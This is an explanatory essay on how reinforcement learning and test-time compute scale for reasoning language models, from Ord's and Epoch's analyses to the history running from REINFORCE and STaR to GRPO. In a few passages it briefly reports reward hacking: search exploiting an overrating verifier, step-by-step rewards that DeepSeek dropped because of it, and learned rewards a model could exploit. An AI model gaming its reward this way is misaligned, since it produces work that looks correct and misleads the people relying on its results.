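A training budget of about a million answers allows 2,000 steps with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, or 125 steps with 32 problems and 256 attempts at each. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three models, Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget. Runs with few attempts improved quickly but levelled off sooner than runs with many. On hard problems, extra attempts make at least one success more likely. If the model succeeds once in a thousand tries on average,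 512 attempts have a 40 percent chance of including a success, compared with 1.6 percent for 16.

In one set of runs, however, raising the number of attempts from 512 to as many as 2,048 brought no further improvement. Cheng, Xie and colleagues expected this because the model and the set of problems stayed fixed. They compare it to enlarging a model in pretraining without giving it more text.

The size of the base model seems to matter a great deal. Tang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning directly on two base models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. After the first stage, the larger model scored 84.2 percent on the 2026 AIME and the smaller one 65.3 percent. The gap is between 16 and 22 percentage points on all six exams that both models took, and it is smallest on the exam where both did worst, so the scores only partly support the paper's claim that the gap widens on harder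 tests. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a scaling curve. The experiment does show that RLVR still works on a base model with a trillion parameters, which was not obvious, because small numerical errors can make these runs collapse.

A study of chess comes closer to measuring the relationship. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small language models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was right. Chess made it affordable to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning, in 36 combinations. They fitted

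R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where R is the share of puzzles solved on a single attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement learning compute. The first term means that a better-pretrained model ends up at a higher level for the same reinforcement learning. The second term means that it also improves faster, since g grows with the amount of pretraining text.

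As a scaling axis, reinforcement learning depends partly on pretraining, because it produced little improvement when started too early, on a weakly pretrained model. But under the fitted law, reinforcement learning's best share of a fixed budget rises from about 20 percent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one of 680 million. If reinforcement learning were merely a less efficient way to get what pretraining provides, its best share would be zero.

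Reinforcement learning looks less independent of pretraining when a puzzle counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. By that measure, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did little for the larger models and that more pretraining was often the better use of compute. They repeated part of the study with a billion-parameter mathematics model and again found that reinforcement learning produced gains faster after more pretraining. They did not work out the best split of compute between the two for that model, and nobody knows whether the chess percentages hold for models a thousand times larger.

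### Ord's efficiency argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in two essays from October 2025 that reinforcement learning uses compute very inefficiently and will soon stop being worthwhile.

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that RL gives a model far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, and Toby Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model may write 10,000 tokens before it gets any feedback, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On tasks that take a million tokens, the gap grows to a factor of about 3 million. The reward carries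 a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1 percent, it carries about 0.08 bits on average.

Ord added that these figures are upper limits, that a developer can give partial credit, and that some information is worth more than other information. R1-Zero suggests that the last caveat is important. Its 5.3 million accuracy rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, while pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits per token, provided about 44 trillion. Yet those rewards raised the number of exam problems the model solved from 5 to 23, so counting bits does not predict the size of the gain. Perhaps a bit about whether a solution works is worth far more than a bit about the next word on a web page, or perhaps the model already had most of the ability it needed and required only a little guidance to use it.

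Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody was aiming at. If he is right, gains from reinforcement learning will stay closer to the tasks developers choose to train on than gains from pretraining do.

The other essay has a more direct argument. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in the compute spent on answering raised accuracy on the mathematics exam from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. The slope is about half as steep, so a rise from 20 to 80 percent would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. (His rounded percentages give nearer 4,000, and o3's training curve, which he used as a check, gives about 7,000.)

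Ord then extended the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. By earlier estimates, matching one such step by using more compute per answer takes about 1,000 times more. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, so matching the step would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Like Amodei, Ord attributes the cheap early gains to the low starting point. When a tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, the difference is barely noticeable. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

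Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and Ord had to estimate the slopes from a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. Epoch interprets results from Khatri and colleagues as showing that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO, although those results used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost.

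These objections matter because Ord's estimates depend exponentially on the slope. If the slope doubled, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to a hundredfold one, and the millionfold increase to a thousandfold one. But someone would have to find a way to double the slope, the gain would come only once, and on a sigmoid curve a steeper climb reaches the ceiling sooner unless the ceiling rises too. Ord also extrapolates from a slope measured on particular base models, whereas Shen and colleagues found in chess that the slope gets steeper with more pretraining. A company that scales pretraining and reinforcement learning together should therefore do better than Ord's figures imply, though one that tries to replace pretraining with reinforcement learning probably would not.

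Ord's cost argument still holds, because it depends only on a roughly logarithmic curve and a low starting point, neither of which is seriously disputed.

### How far it can go

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis reached a similar conclusion from the amount of compute used. OpenAI had said that o3, which followed o1 by about four months, used ten times as much training compute. Epoch estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶. That leaves room for a little over two tenfold increases, which would take about nine months at OpenAI's pace. After that, Epoch expected reinforcement learning compute to grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and thought that progress in reasoning might slow as well.

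The first part of the forecast seems to have come true early for at least one company. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which pretraining and reinforcement learning appeared to use equal compute. That October, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had not reached it. The rest of the forecast can't be checked reliably against 2026 because the leading developers do not publish what share of their compute goes to reinforcement learning. Epoch's reply to Ord in February 2026 still relied on the o1 and o3 charts and on academic runs. It also suggested that much of the effort since o3 had gone into new kinds of tasks, which compute totals would not show.

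Epoch raised another limit, which money alone may not remove. Reinforcement learning needs problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. As the model improves, it starts to solve some of these problems every time, and their advantages are then all zero. Somebody has to find or write harder problems, along with a reliable way to check the answers.

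## Test-time compute as a scaling axis

Test-time compute is used after training, each time the model answers, so it does not depend on a supply of new training problems. A company pays for a reinforcement learning run once, but doubling the length of the answers roughly doubles the cost of running the model for as long as people use it.

### Longer chains and more attempts

A model can use more compute on one question in two ways. In sequential scaling, it writes a longer chain of thought, in which it can build on earlier steps and go back when it notices a mistake. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a rule selects an answer from them. These attempts can't build on each other, but they can run at the same time, so a hundred need not take longer than one.

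The benefit of more attempts is easy to calculate. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct, which researchers call coverage, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, 10 attempts will include a correct answer about 18 percent of the time, and 100 attempts about 87 percent of the time. The probability that k attempts include a correct answer, averaged over a set of problems, is called pass@k.

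Pass@100 also depends on how the success rate varies between problems. A model that always solves 2 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 98 also has a 2 percent average, but its pass@100 is still 2 percent. Most exams have problems of many difficulties. Suppose an exam has five equal groups of problems, with success rates of 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percent. Coverage is then about 15 percent with 10 attempts, 35 percent with 100 and 55 percent with 1,000. Each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because the model then solves most of one more group. So repeated guessing can produce a straight line on a logarithmic axis if the exam has enough problems of the right difficulty.

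Coverage is useful only if something can recognise the correct answer. At a 2 percent success rate, about 98 of the 100 attempts are wrong, so a majority vote is unlikely to find the right one. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that problems vary in how much they benefit from more thinking time. Extra time helps with a Sudoku, because a solution is hard to find and easy to check, but it doesn't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they don't already know it.

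OpenAI's results for o1 show how much the selection rule matters. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt per problem, 83 percent with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the same 64-way vote raised the score only from 77.3 to 78.0 percent, and it slightly lowered the score on the biology questions.

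OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points when a selection program chose the 50 from a larger pool, and would have averaged 156 with 50 chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. The model could evidently write gold-medal solutions, but neither it nor the selection program could reliably identify them.

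### The two o1 plots

The claim that test-time compute is a scaling axis became widely known through two scatter plots in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both plot accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for compute spent on reinforcement learning and the other for compute spent on answering. In both, accuracy rises fairly steadily with compute. The plots show accuracy with a single answer per problem, so the gains in the test-time plot presumably come from longer chains of thought and not from several guesses.

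The plots don't show amounts of compute on their axes, so Ord could only estimate the slopes. OpenAI mentioned a "maximal test-time compute setting" but did not say how it varied the thinking time. It also did not say how long the chains were during training, or whether the model was allowed the same amount of thinking for every point on the training plot. If the chains grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, the training plot includes some of the benefit of test-time compute.

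How OpenAI varied the thinking time matters because a developer can get a rising accuracy curve by cutting a model off early. If a model normally needs 8,000 tokens to solve a problem but is made to answer after 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000, accuracy will rise with the limit, but raising the limit to 16,000 may add nothing. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined attempts to reproduce o1's curve by fine-tuning models on the long solutions of reasoning models, and attributed most of the apparent scaling to such limits. In tests that instead lengthened the reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop, the model sometimes switched back and forth between answers.

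The same paper argues that o1 and R1 differ from these imitations because they learned to write longer chains of thought during reinforcement learning and, in doing so, beat their earlier best scores. This is well documented for R1-Zero, but the o1 plots fit both a model that keeps improving as it thinks longer and one that only needs enough tokens to finish.

### Searching longer in games

Game programs had benefited from extra computing time long before o1. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, spent about 30 seconds on a move, searching a tree of possible moves and replies. Brown, who had worked on poker, recalled that AlphaGo was noticeably worse than the top human players when it had to move instantly. He added that this kind of search does not work in poker. The methods for using extra time were specific to particular games, even when the neural networks behind them were general.

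Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how well search can substitute for training. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks on Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. During training, each program searched 64 nodes (roughly, board positions) before every move. Jones then tested programs trained on the largest board, 9 × 9, with searches of 1 to 512 nodes.

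A program trained with ten times more compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute per move. Jones was surprised that training and search substituted for each other so easily. His explanation was that search has to improve only the decision at hand, while training has to improve play across all positions.

His exchange rate also helps decide whether to put more compute into training or search. Let T be the compute for training and P the compute for all future play. Training ten times longer changes the total from T + P to 10T + P/15, which is lower once P exceeds about 9.6T. Longer training therefore makes sense for a program that will play millions of games, but a program that will play only a few should search more instead.

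Each Hex program's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so the gains eventually levelled off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted a formula to Jones's data that accurately predicted the effect of larger searches. It also points out that the search in training stayed at 64 nodes, so all the variation came from test-time compute. Searches larger than those used in training still made the programs stronger.

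### Snell and colleagues on language models

A month before o1, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) asked the same question about language models. It tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 school competition problems, sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

One set of experiments gave the model a learned verifier, a second model that scores each step of a solution. In *best-of-N*, the model writes N complete solutions and the verifier picks one. In *beam search*, the verifier scores several possible next steps, and the model continues from those with the highest scores. Beam search was better than best-of-N with few attempts but often worse with many. On easy problems, more beam search lowered accuracy because it found bad solutions that the verifier scored too highly. Some of these ended in repetitive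 filler, and others had only one or two steps. This resembles reward hacking, except that the model's parameters never change. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no method made much progress.

In other experiments, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the model to revise its answers, because earlier work had found that asking a model to correct itself did little good. Each training example showed up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At test time, accuracy kept rising past the fourth revision. But the model turned about 38 percent of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so it still needed a vote or a verifier to choose among the revisions. Easy problems did best with all the compute spent on revisions, and hard problems with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

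They then compared extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger. Training takes about 6N operations per token and answering about 2N, where N is the number of parameters, so a model M times larger multiplies both costs by M. A developer who keeps the small model can spend the difference on its answers. For the same total, the compute for answering can grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1) / R

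where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, divided by the number it saw in pretraining. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model can use about 258 times as much compute on each answer. With R = 22, for a heavily used model, it can use only about 16 times as much.

At low values of R, the small model with extra compute usually did better on easy and medium problems. The larger model usually did better on hard problems and under heavy use. Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and pretraining compute are not exchangeable one for one. This fits the coverage formula, in which extra attempts barely help when p is close to zero.

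The comparison favours the small model in two ways. The larger model got only one attempt at each problem, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to measure each problem's difficulty. That measurement took 2,048 attempts per problem, eight times the largest budget in the search experiments.

Later work strengthened the result on mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters and a well-chosen search method beat one with 405 billion on 500 competition problems, and that the best method depended on the model and the verifier as well as the problem's difficulty. The reasoning models brought a larger change, because they learned to check and revise their work within a single chain of thought, without a separate verifier. Hunter Lightman, who had worked mostly on improving models at mathematics while at OpenAI, said in the Sequoia Capital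 interview that he had not expected a next-token predictor to recover from a mistake. He became convinced when he read chains in which the model did so and saw it outscore the team's purpose-built systems.

### When longer chains do not help

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, doubted that open reasoning models improved with longer chains of thought. They tested Alibaba's QwQ, several versions of R1, and LIMO on mathematics and science questions. They had each model answer every question five times and sorted the answers by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest but were not consistently more accurate. For the same question, correct answers were shorter on average than wrong ones.

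That doesn't show that length causes mistakes. A model that makes an early mistake may keep writing because it detects an inconsistency, in which case the mistake causes the length. Zeng and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They took finished solutions to AIME problems, removed the final answer, and made the model continue with "Wait" or "Alternatively" up to 40 times. QwQ and the smallest R1 model got steadily worse, while two larger R1 versions and LIMO improved at first and then fluctuated. The models corrected fewer than 10 percent of their wrong answers, and the two larger R1 versions kept the same wrong answer at least 70 percent of the time. For QwQ and R1, fresh attempts gave better coverage than further revision.

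These results seriously undermine the idea that making a reasoning model write more will improve it, but they cast less doubt on o1's plot. The R1 versions in the revision experiment were small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions, without R1's reinforcement learning. The experiment also forced the models to continue past the point where they would have stopped. A model might use extra time well when it continues on its own, but badly when it is pushed to reconsider a finished answer.

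### The same question in 2026

The best check on newer models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far more tokens than most published tests allow. When the text grew too long, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers to each task. In half the runs it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other half only that the answer had been received.

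The table gives the average gain when the budget was raised from the top of the usual range to the highest level tested. The last column converts each gain into points per tenfold increase in budget, assuming that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Maximum budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
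| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores look flat only because the benchmark's usual budget was already close to the maximum. HealthBench scores barely improved over a 600-fold increase in budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on 12 problems and varied widely between models. In separate cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

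So by 2026 extra compute clearly helped on some kinds of task. But McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the submissions was right, so their curves can never fall. A model that found the right answer and then abandoned it, as some of the 2025 models did, still got credit. When they counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall, because the models kept correct solutions once they had them.

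Feedback also still mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, which the models took without tools. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it was not. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the model could run code, feedback made no significant difference to eventual success. The 2025 finding that models are poor at correcting themselves still seems to hold when they have nothing to check their work against.

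Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that a model may use more tokens because it uses more on the same task, or because it has taken on a larger task that would also have cost more to give to a person. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* (2026) reports that token use rises with human working time along a power law, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Rising token use is therefore weak evidence that test-time compute is a scaling axis. The Institute's experiments separate the two causes by holding the tasks fixed and raising the token budget.

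### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

James Tillman's essay *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published on 9 November 2026 for the research organization Forethought, makes a distinction that helps explain why the results disagree. Tillman separates improvement up to the most compute per task that the model used in training from improvement beyond that point, which he calls *compute extrapolation*. Suppose a model wrote chains of up to 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. It has some compute extrapolation if it is more accurate with a million tokens than with 100,000, and none if its accuracy stops rising at 100,000.

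A single unusually long training task would make a strict maximum misleading, so Tillman defines the training limit N by share of compute: tasks that use no more than N each account for 99 percent of all the compute in training. He then describes extrapolation by two numbers. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* compares the gain beyond N with the gain that the earlier curve would predict. If f(C) is the curve fitted below N, extended to a larger amount of compute C, the slope is the number s for which

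performance at C = f(N) + s × [f(C) − f(N)]

For example, suppose a model scores 50 percent at N, after gaining 10 points from each earlier tenfold increase. At 10N, it would score 60 percent with a slope of 1, 55 percent with a slope of 0.5, and 50 percent with a slope of 0.

Tillman thinks o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his essay, perhaps only in some domains. *e3*, a 2025 paper on training models to explore, independently supports the claim about early models. It found that most existing reasoning models improved little when given more tokens than they were trained to use. It also found that models kept improving past that budget if they were trained to try several hypotheses and to combine steps such as generating, checking and refining before committing to an answer.

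The claim about recent models is harder to test because, as Tillman acknowledges, people outside the companies don't know how much compute each training task used. The UK study's budget of 10 million tokens is about 150 times R1-Zero's maximum answer length. Repeating R1-Zero's 5.3 million training attempts at that size would take 53 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for pretraining. So most training attempts in 2025 and early 2026 were probably shorter than the study's longest runs. But a company could train on fewer, longer tasks. The study also counted text again each time a model reread it, so its token totals are larger than they would be for a chain of thought of the same length.

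Some of these long runs may also differ less from training than their length suggests. Snell and colleagues extended their revision model to 64 steps but showed it only the last four answers each time, so every step looked like one from training. The summaries in the UK study have a similar effect because they keep the model's working text short enough to fit in its context. This kind of extrapolation depends on whether a model can make progress over many ordinary steps without losing track, which is a different skill from writing one very long chain.

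### An axis of its own, or one that training creates

Parallel attempts work with any model that sometimes succeeds, even one trained without reinforcement learning. Snell and colleagues got gains from them with a model that predates o1. With a reliable checker, adding attempts can keep helping as their number grows by several factors of ten, and the model's success rates determine the curve of improvement. Without a reliable checker, adding attempts stops helping much earlier.

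For long chains, whether test-time compute is an independent axis depends on whether a model keeps improving beyond the chain length it was trained on, N. If it improves with thinking time only up to N, thinking time and reinforcement learning belong to one axis, for the same reason that parameters and text form a single pretraining axis. A developer who wanted to go further would have to train on longer chains, and o1's two plots would show two aspects of the same investment. If the model keeps improving at 100N, a user can get better performance from a finished model by letting it think longer, and the case for an independent axis is much stronger.

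The Hex programs met it over a modest range, since they trained with 64 nodes and still benefited from larger searches. Language models in 2024 and early 2025 mostly did not, at least with long chains. The models of 2026 probably do on tasks where they can test their own work, such as programming and cybersecurity. Tillman also expects higher ceilings where progress is easy to recognise. But all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, so this doesn't extend to every task.

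Even then, training affects how much extra spending can improve results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the UK study levelled off earlier than their successors. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, similarly observes that new models tend to reach some scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any cost. A developer can't get a 2026 model's performance from a 2024 model just by using more tokens, although enough attempts may come close on an easy enough problem.

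## How much of the method was already known

Long chains of thought help mainly models that have learned to use them through reinforcement learning, so how new the reasoning models were depends largely on that training. OpenAI never published the algorithm it used for o1, so nobody outside the company can settle how new it was. DeepSeek published R1's algorithm, and most of its parts clearly come from earlier work.

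### The learning rule

R1's training descends from REINFORCE, a rule that the computer scientist Ronald Williams published in 1992. When a model gives response o to question q and earns reward r, REINFORCE changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(o | q)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. α is a small step size, and b is a baseline for comparing each response's reward, such as the average reward so far. The rule uses no information about why a response succeeded, so the reward can come from anything that produces a number, including an answer key or a set of software tests. Its weakness is noise, since one lucky response can move the parameters far in a bad direction.

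OpenAI's Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, reduces this danger by discouraging large changes in a single update. OpenAI used PPO to train agents for the video game Dota 2 and later for RLHF in InstructGPT. So OpenAI had been running reinforcement learning on language models for years before o1, though with a learned reward that the model could exploit. PPO normally trains a second network to supply the baseline, which takes a lot of memory and compute when the model is large. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in February 2024, instead uses the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline.

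DeepSeek first used GRPO on a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, with a learned reward and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. This raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. With R1-Zero, GRPO raised accuracy on the AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The exams differ, and the smaller model had less to gain because it had already learned from worked solutions. The algorithm was nearly the same in both cases, but R1-Zero started from a base model about a hundred times larger, used automatic checks instead of a learned reward, and could give answers of up to 65,536 tokens.

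Khatri and colleagues describe their ScaleRL recipe as "integrating existing methods, rather than inventing novel methods." Its update rule combines a plain policy gradient, which is essentially Williams's rule, with a cap on probability ratios that they trace to a 2008 paper. That combination, however, dates from 2025, as does the system that lets the model keep writing answers while training continues. The update rule reached a much higher asymptote than a popular 2025 variant of GRPO. "Existing" therefore means existing by the autumn of 2025. The recipe is good evidence that reinforcement learning can scale without one big algorithmic invention, but it doesn't show that every useful part was available before o1.

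### What the Go programs contributed

AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and it searched ahead before each move. Its successor AlphaZero (2017) learned without human games and played better. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said many researchers came to see the human data as an impurity and concentrated on learning from scratch. He thought this was partly why the GPT approach got little attention outside OpenAI at first. After GPT-3 succeeded without reinforcement learning, many people lost faith in reinforcement learning.

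The reasoning models returned to AlphaGo's order of training, first imitating people and then improving through reward. Like AlphaGo, they also take time before acting. As far as outsiders can tell, they did not need AlphaGo's search method, Monte Carlo tree search. DeepSeek tried it while developing R1 and reported that text has far too many possible continuations for it to scale well. Most requests to a language model also lack a clear result like the win or loss that ends a game of Go.

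### Learning from written steps

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained language models to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before answering. This greatly improved the models' performance on tasks such as long addition and predicting what a program will do. But the training examples had to include the steps. A short program can generate them for addition, because the procedure is known, but nobody can write such a program for a hard mathematics problem.

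Chain-of-thought prompting removed the need for such a dataset in 2022, since a few worked examples in the prompt were enough. But it didn't change the model's parameters, and Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) observed in *STaR* that models prompted this way generally did much worse than models fine-tuned to give the answer directly.

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is probably the closest ancestor of R1-Zero. The model starts with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers, and then repeats a loop:

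1. It writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps only the chains that led to the correct answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the original model on those chains and uses the result for the next round.

Zelikman and colleagues tried this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 72.5 percent, compared with 60.0 percent when it was fine-tuned to answer directly and 73.0 percent for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On addition problems with numbers of up to five digits, it scored 89.5 percent after 16 rounds. With prompting alone, it had solved fewer than 1 percent of the two-digit problems.

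STaR also showed that its loop of sampling answers and training on the correct ones approximates reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the baseline is zero, Williams's rule changes nothing after a wrong answer, which has the same effect as discarding it. If 2 of 8 attempts are correct, STaR learns from those 2 and ignores the other 6. GRPO subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, so the 6 failures make the model less likely to repeat those attempts. Williams's rule had allowed for such a baseline thirty years earlier.

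STaR eventually stalls if it only discards wrong answers, because the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer. Zelikman and colleagues therefore showed the model the correct answer, had it write a justification, and trained it as if it had never seen the hint. This helped, although a chain written to justify a known answer may be a poor guide to finding an unknown one. Unlike R1-Zero, STaR made one attempt at each question, always chose the most probable token, and restarted from the original model every round. Its chains were also short, with only three sentences in the published example.

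This work was well enough known by December 2022 that the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) had a subsection on models that improve by training on their own reasoning. Another survey, *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), describes two successors. V-STaR made use of the wrong solutions too, by training a verifier on them, and improved accuracy on common coding and mathematics tests by 4 to 17 percent. Quiet-STaR had a model generate a hidden thought alongside each token it predicted.

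Process supervision is a less certain precursor. In 2023 Lightman, who later worked on o1, and others at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a verifier on human labels of whether individual solution steps were right or wrong, then used it to choose among many attempts. This improved the choice of answer, but they did not use the verifier to train the model that wrote the solutions. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards for R1 and gave them up, partly because they led to reward hacking. OpenAI hasn't said whether o1 used them.

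### What was new in 2024

R1-Zero started from a much better model than STaR did. STaR used GPT-J, which could hardly add two-digit numbers when prompted, while DeepSeek's base model already solved about one AIME problem in six. A model can learn from reward only if it sometimes succeeds, so the models that most academics could train in 2022 would have learned almost nothing from problems that hard.

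The automatic checks differed from earlier ones mainly in number. STaR had also used an answer key, but its common-sense test had only 9,741 training questions. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts, enough to go through that set nearly 550 times. As late as 8 August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "production-grade actual RL" on a language model in an open domain at scale. He asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke. OpenAI announced o1 five weeks later, but neither o1 nor R1 really solved this problem. R1 still relied on a learned reward for general requests.

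Another novelty was how little guidance the chains of thought needed. Brown said that the o1 team had long discussed how to get a model to notice mistakes and try other approaches. When they decided to let it think for longer, "at least as a baseline", these behaviours appeared almost by themselves. Lightman recalled that Brown kept suggesting more thinking time, and that the model got better whenever they tried it. Researchers learned that they could leave out special mechanisms for producing these behaviours.

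Long training runs also had to remain stable. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the mismatch. Khatri and colleagues found that some of the designs they tested became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero's training took 100,000 GPU-hours, though on a different type of chip. Lightman said that academics who joined OpenAI were often surprised by how many of its problems were engineering problems. Lists of algorithms rarely include this work, so they make the reasoning models look easier to build than they were.

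### Yao's argument about prior knowledge

*The Second Half*, an April 2025 essay by Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives the best-known explanation of why old algorithms had begun to work so well. Yao divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment (the tasks and their rewards) and the priors (what the system knows before training starts). Researchers spent decades on algorithms and usually started each system from scratch. OpenAI then focused on environments and tried to turn the internet and ordinary computer use into something like a game. It did very well at Dota and at controlling a robotic hand, but it came nowhere near solving computer use, and skills learned in one domain did not transfer to another.

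According to Yao, the missing part was the knowledge that comes from pretraining on language, but that was not enough alone. In 2019 he built an agent on GPT-2 to play text-based games, and it needed millions of steps to improve at one game and was no better at the next. He thought people do better because they can reason before they act. A player who decides that a dungeon is dangerous will look for a weapon, even in an unfamiliar game. Yao therefore proposed treating thoughts as another kind of action.

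In theory, including reasoning among an agent's actions should make learning harder. If one of two boxes contains $1 million, a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With 98 more empty boxes it is worth $10,000, and with infinitely many it is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because they don't change the outside world and their number is unlimited. Yao's explanation is that pretraining exposes a model to many similar thoughts, which gives it some ability to select those that lead to good choices. He admitted that he could not yet fully explain this, but concluded that, with the right priors and with reasoning among the actions, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

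Reinforcement learning experiments mostly support his ranking. Tang and colleagues got far better results from the same training on a larger base model, and in ScaleRL most changes to the algorithm affected how fast performance improved more than its final level. But "most trivial" goes too far, because changing the numerical precision and changing the update rule each raised that level considerably. The timing also counts against priors explaining nearly everything, because OpenAI had GPT-4, a strong pretrained model, at least eighteen months before it released a reasoning model, o1-preview.

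### Algorithm, combination or scale

"New" could mean that someone invented an algorithm, combined known parts in a way nobody had tried, or found that a known method works at a scale where nobody had shown it to work.

The case that reasoning models needed a new algorithm is weak. GRPO is a simpler version of PPO, which builds on REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, by limiting how much each update can change the model. OpenAI may have used an unpublished method in o1, but R1-Zero learned to reason at length with GRPO.

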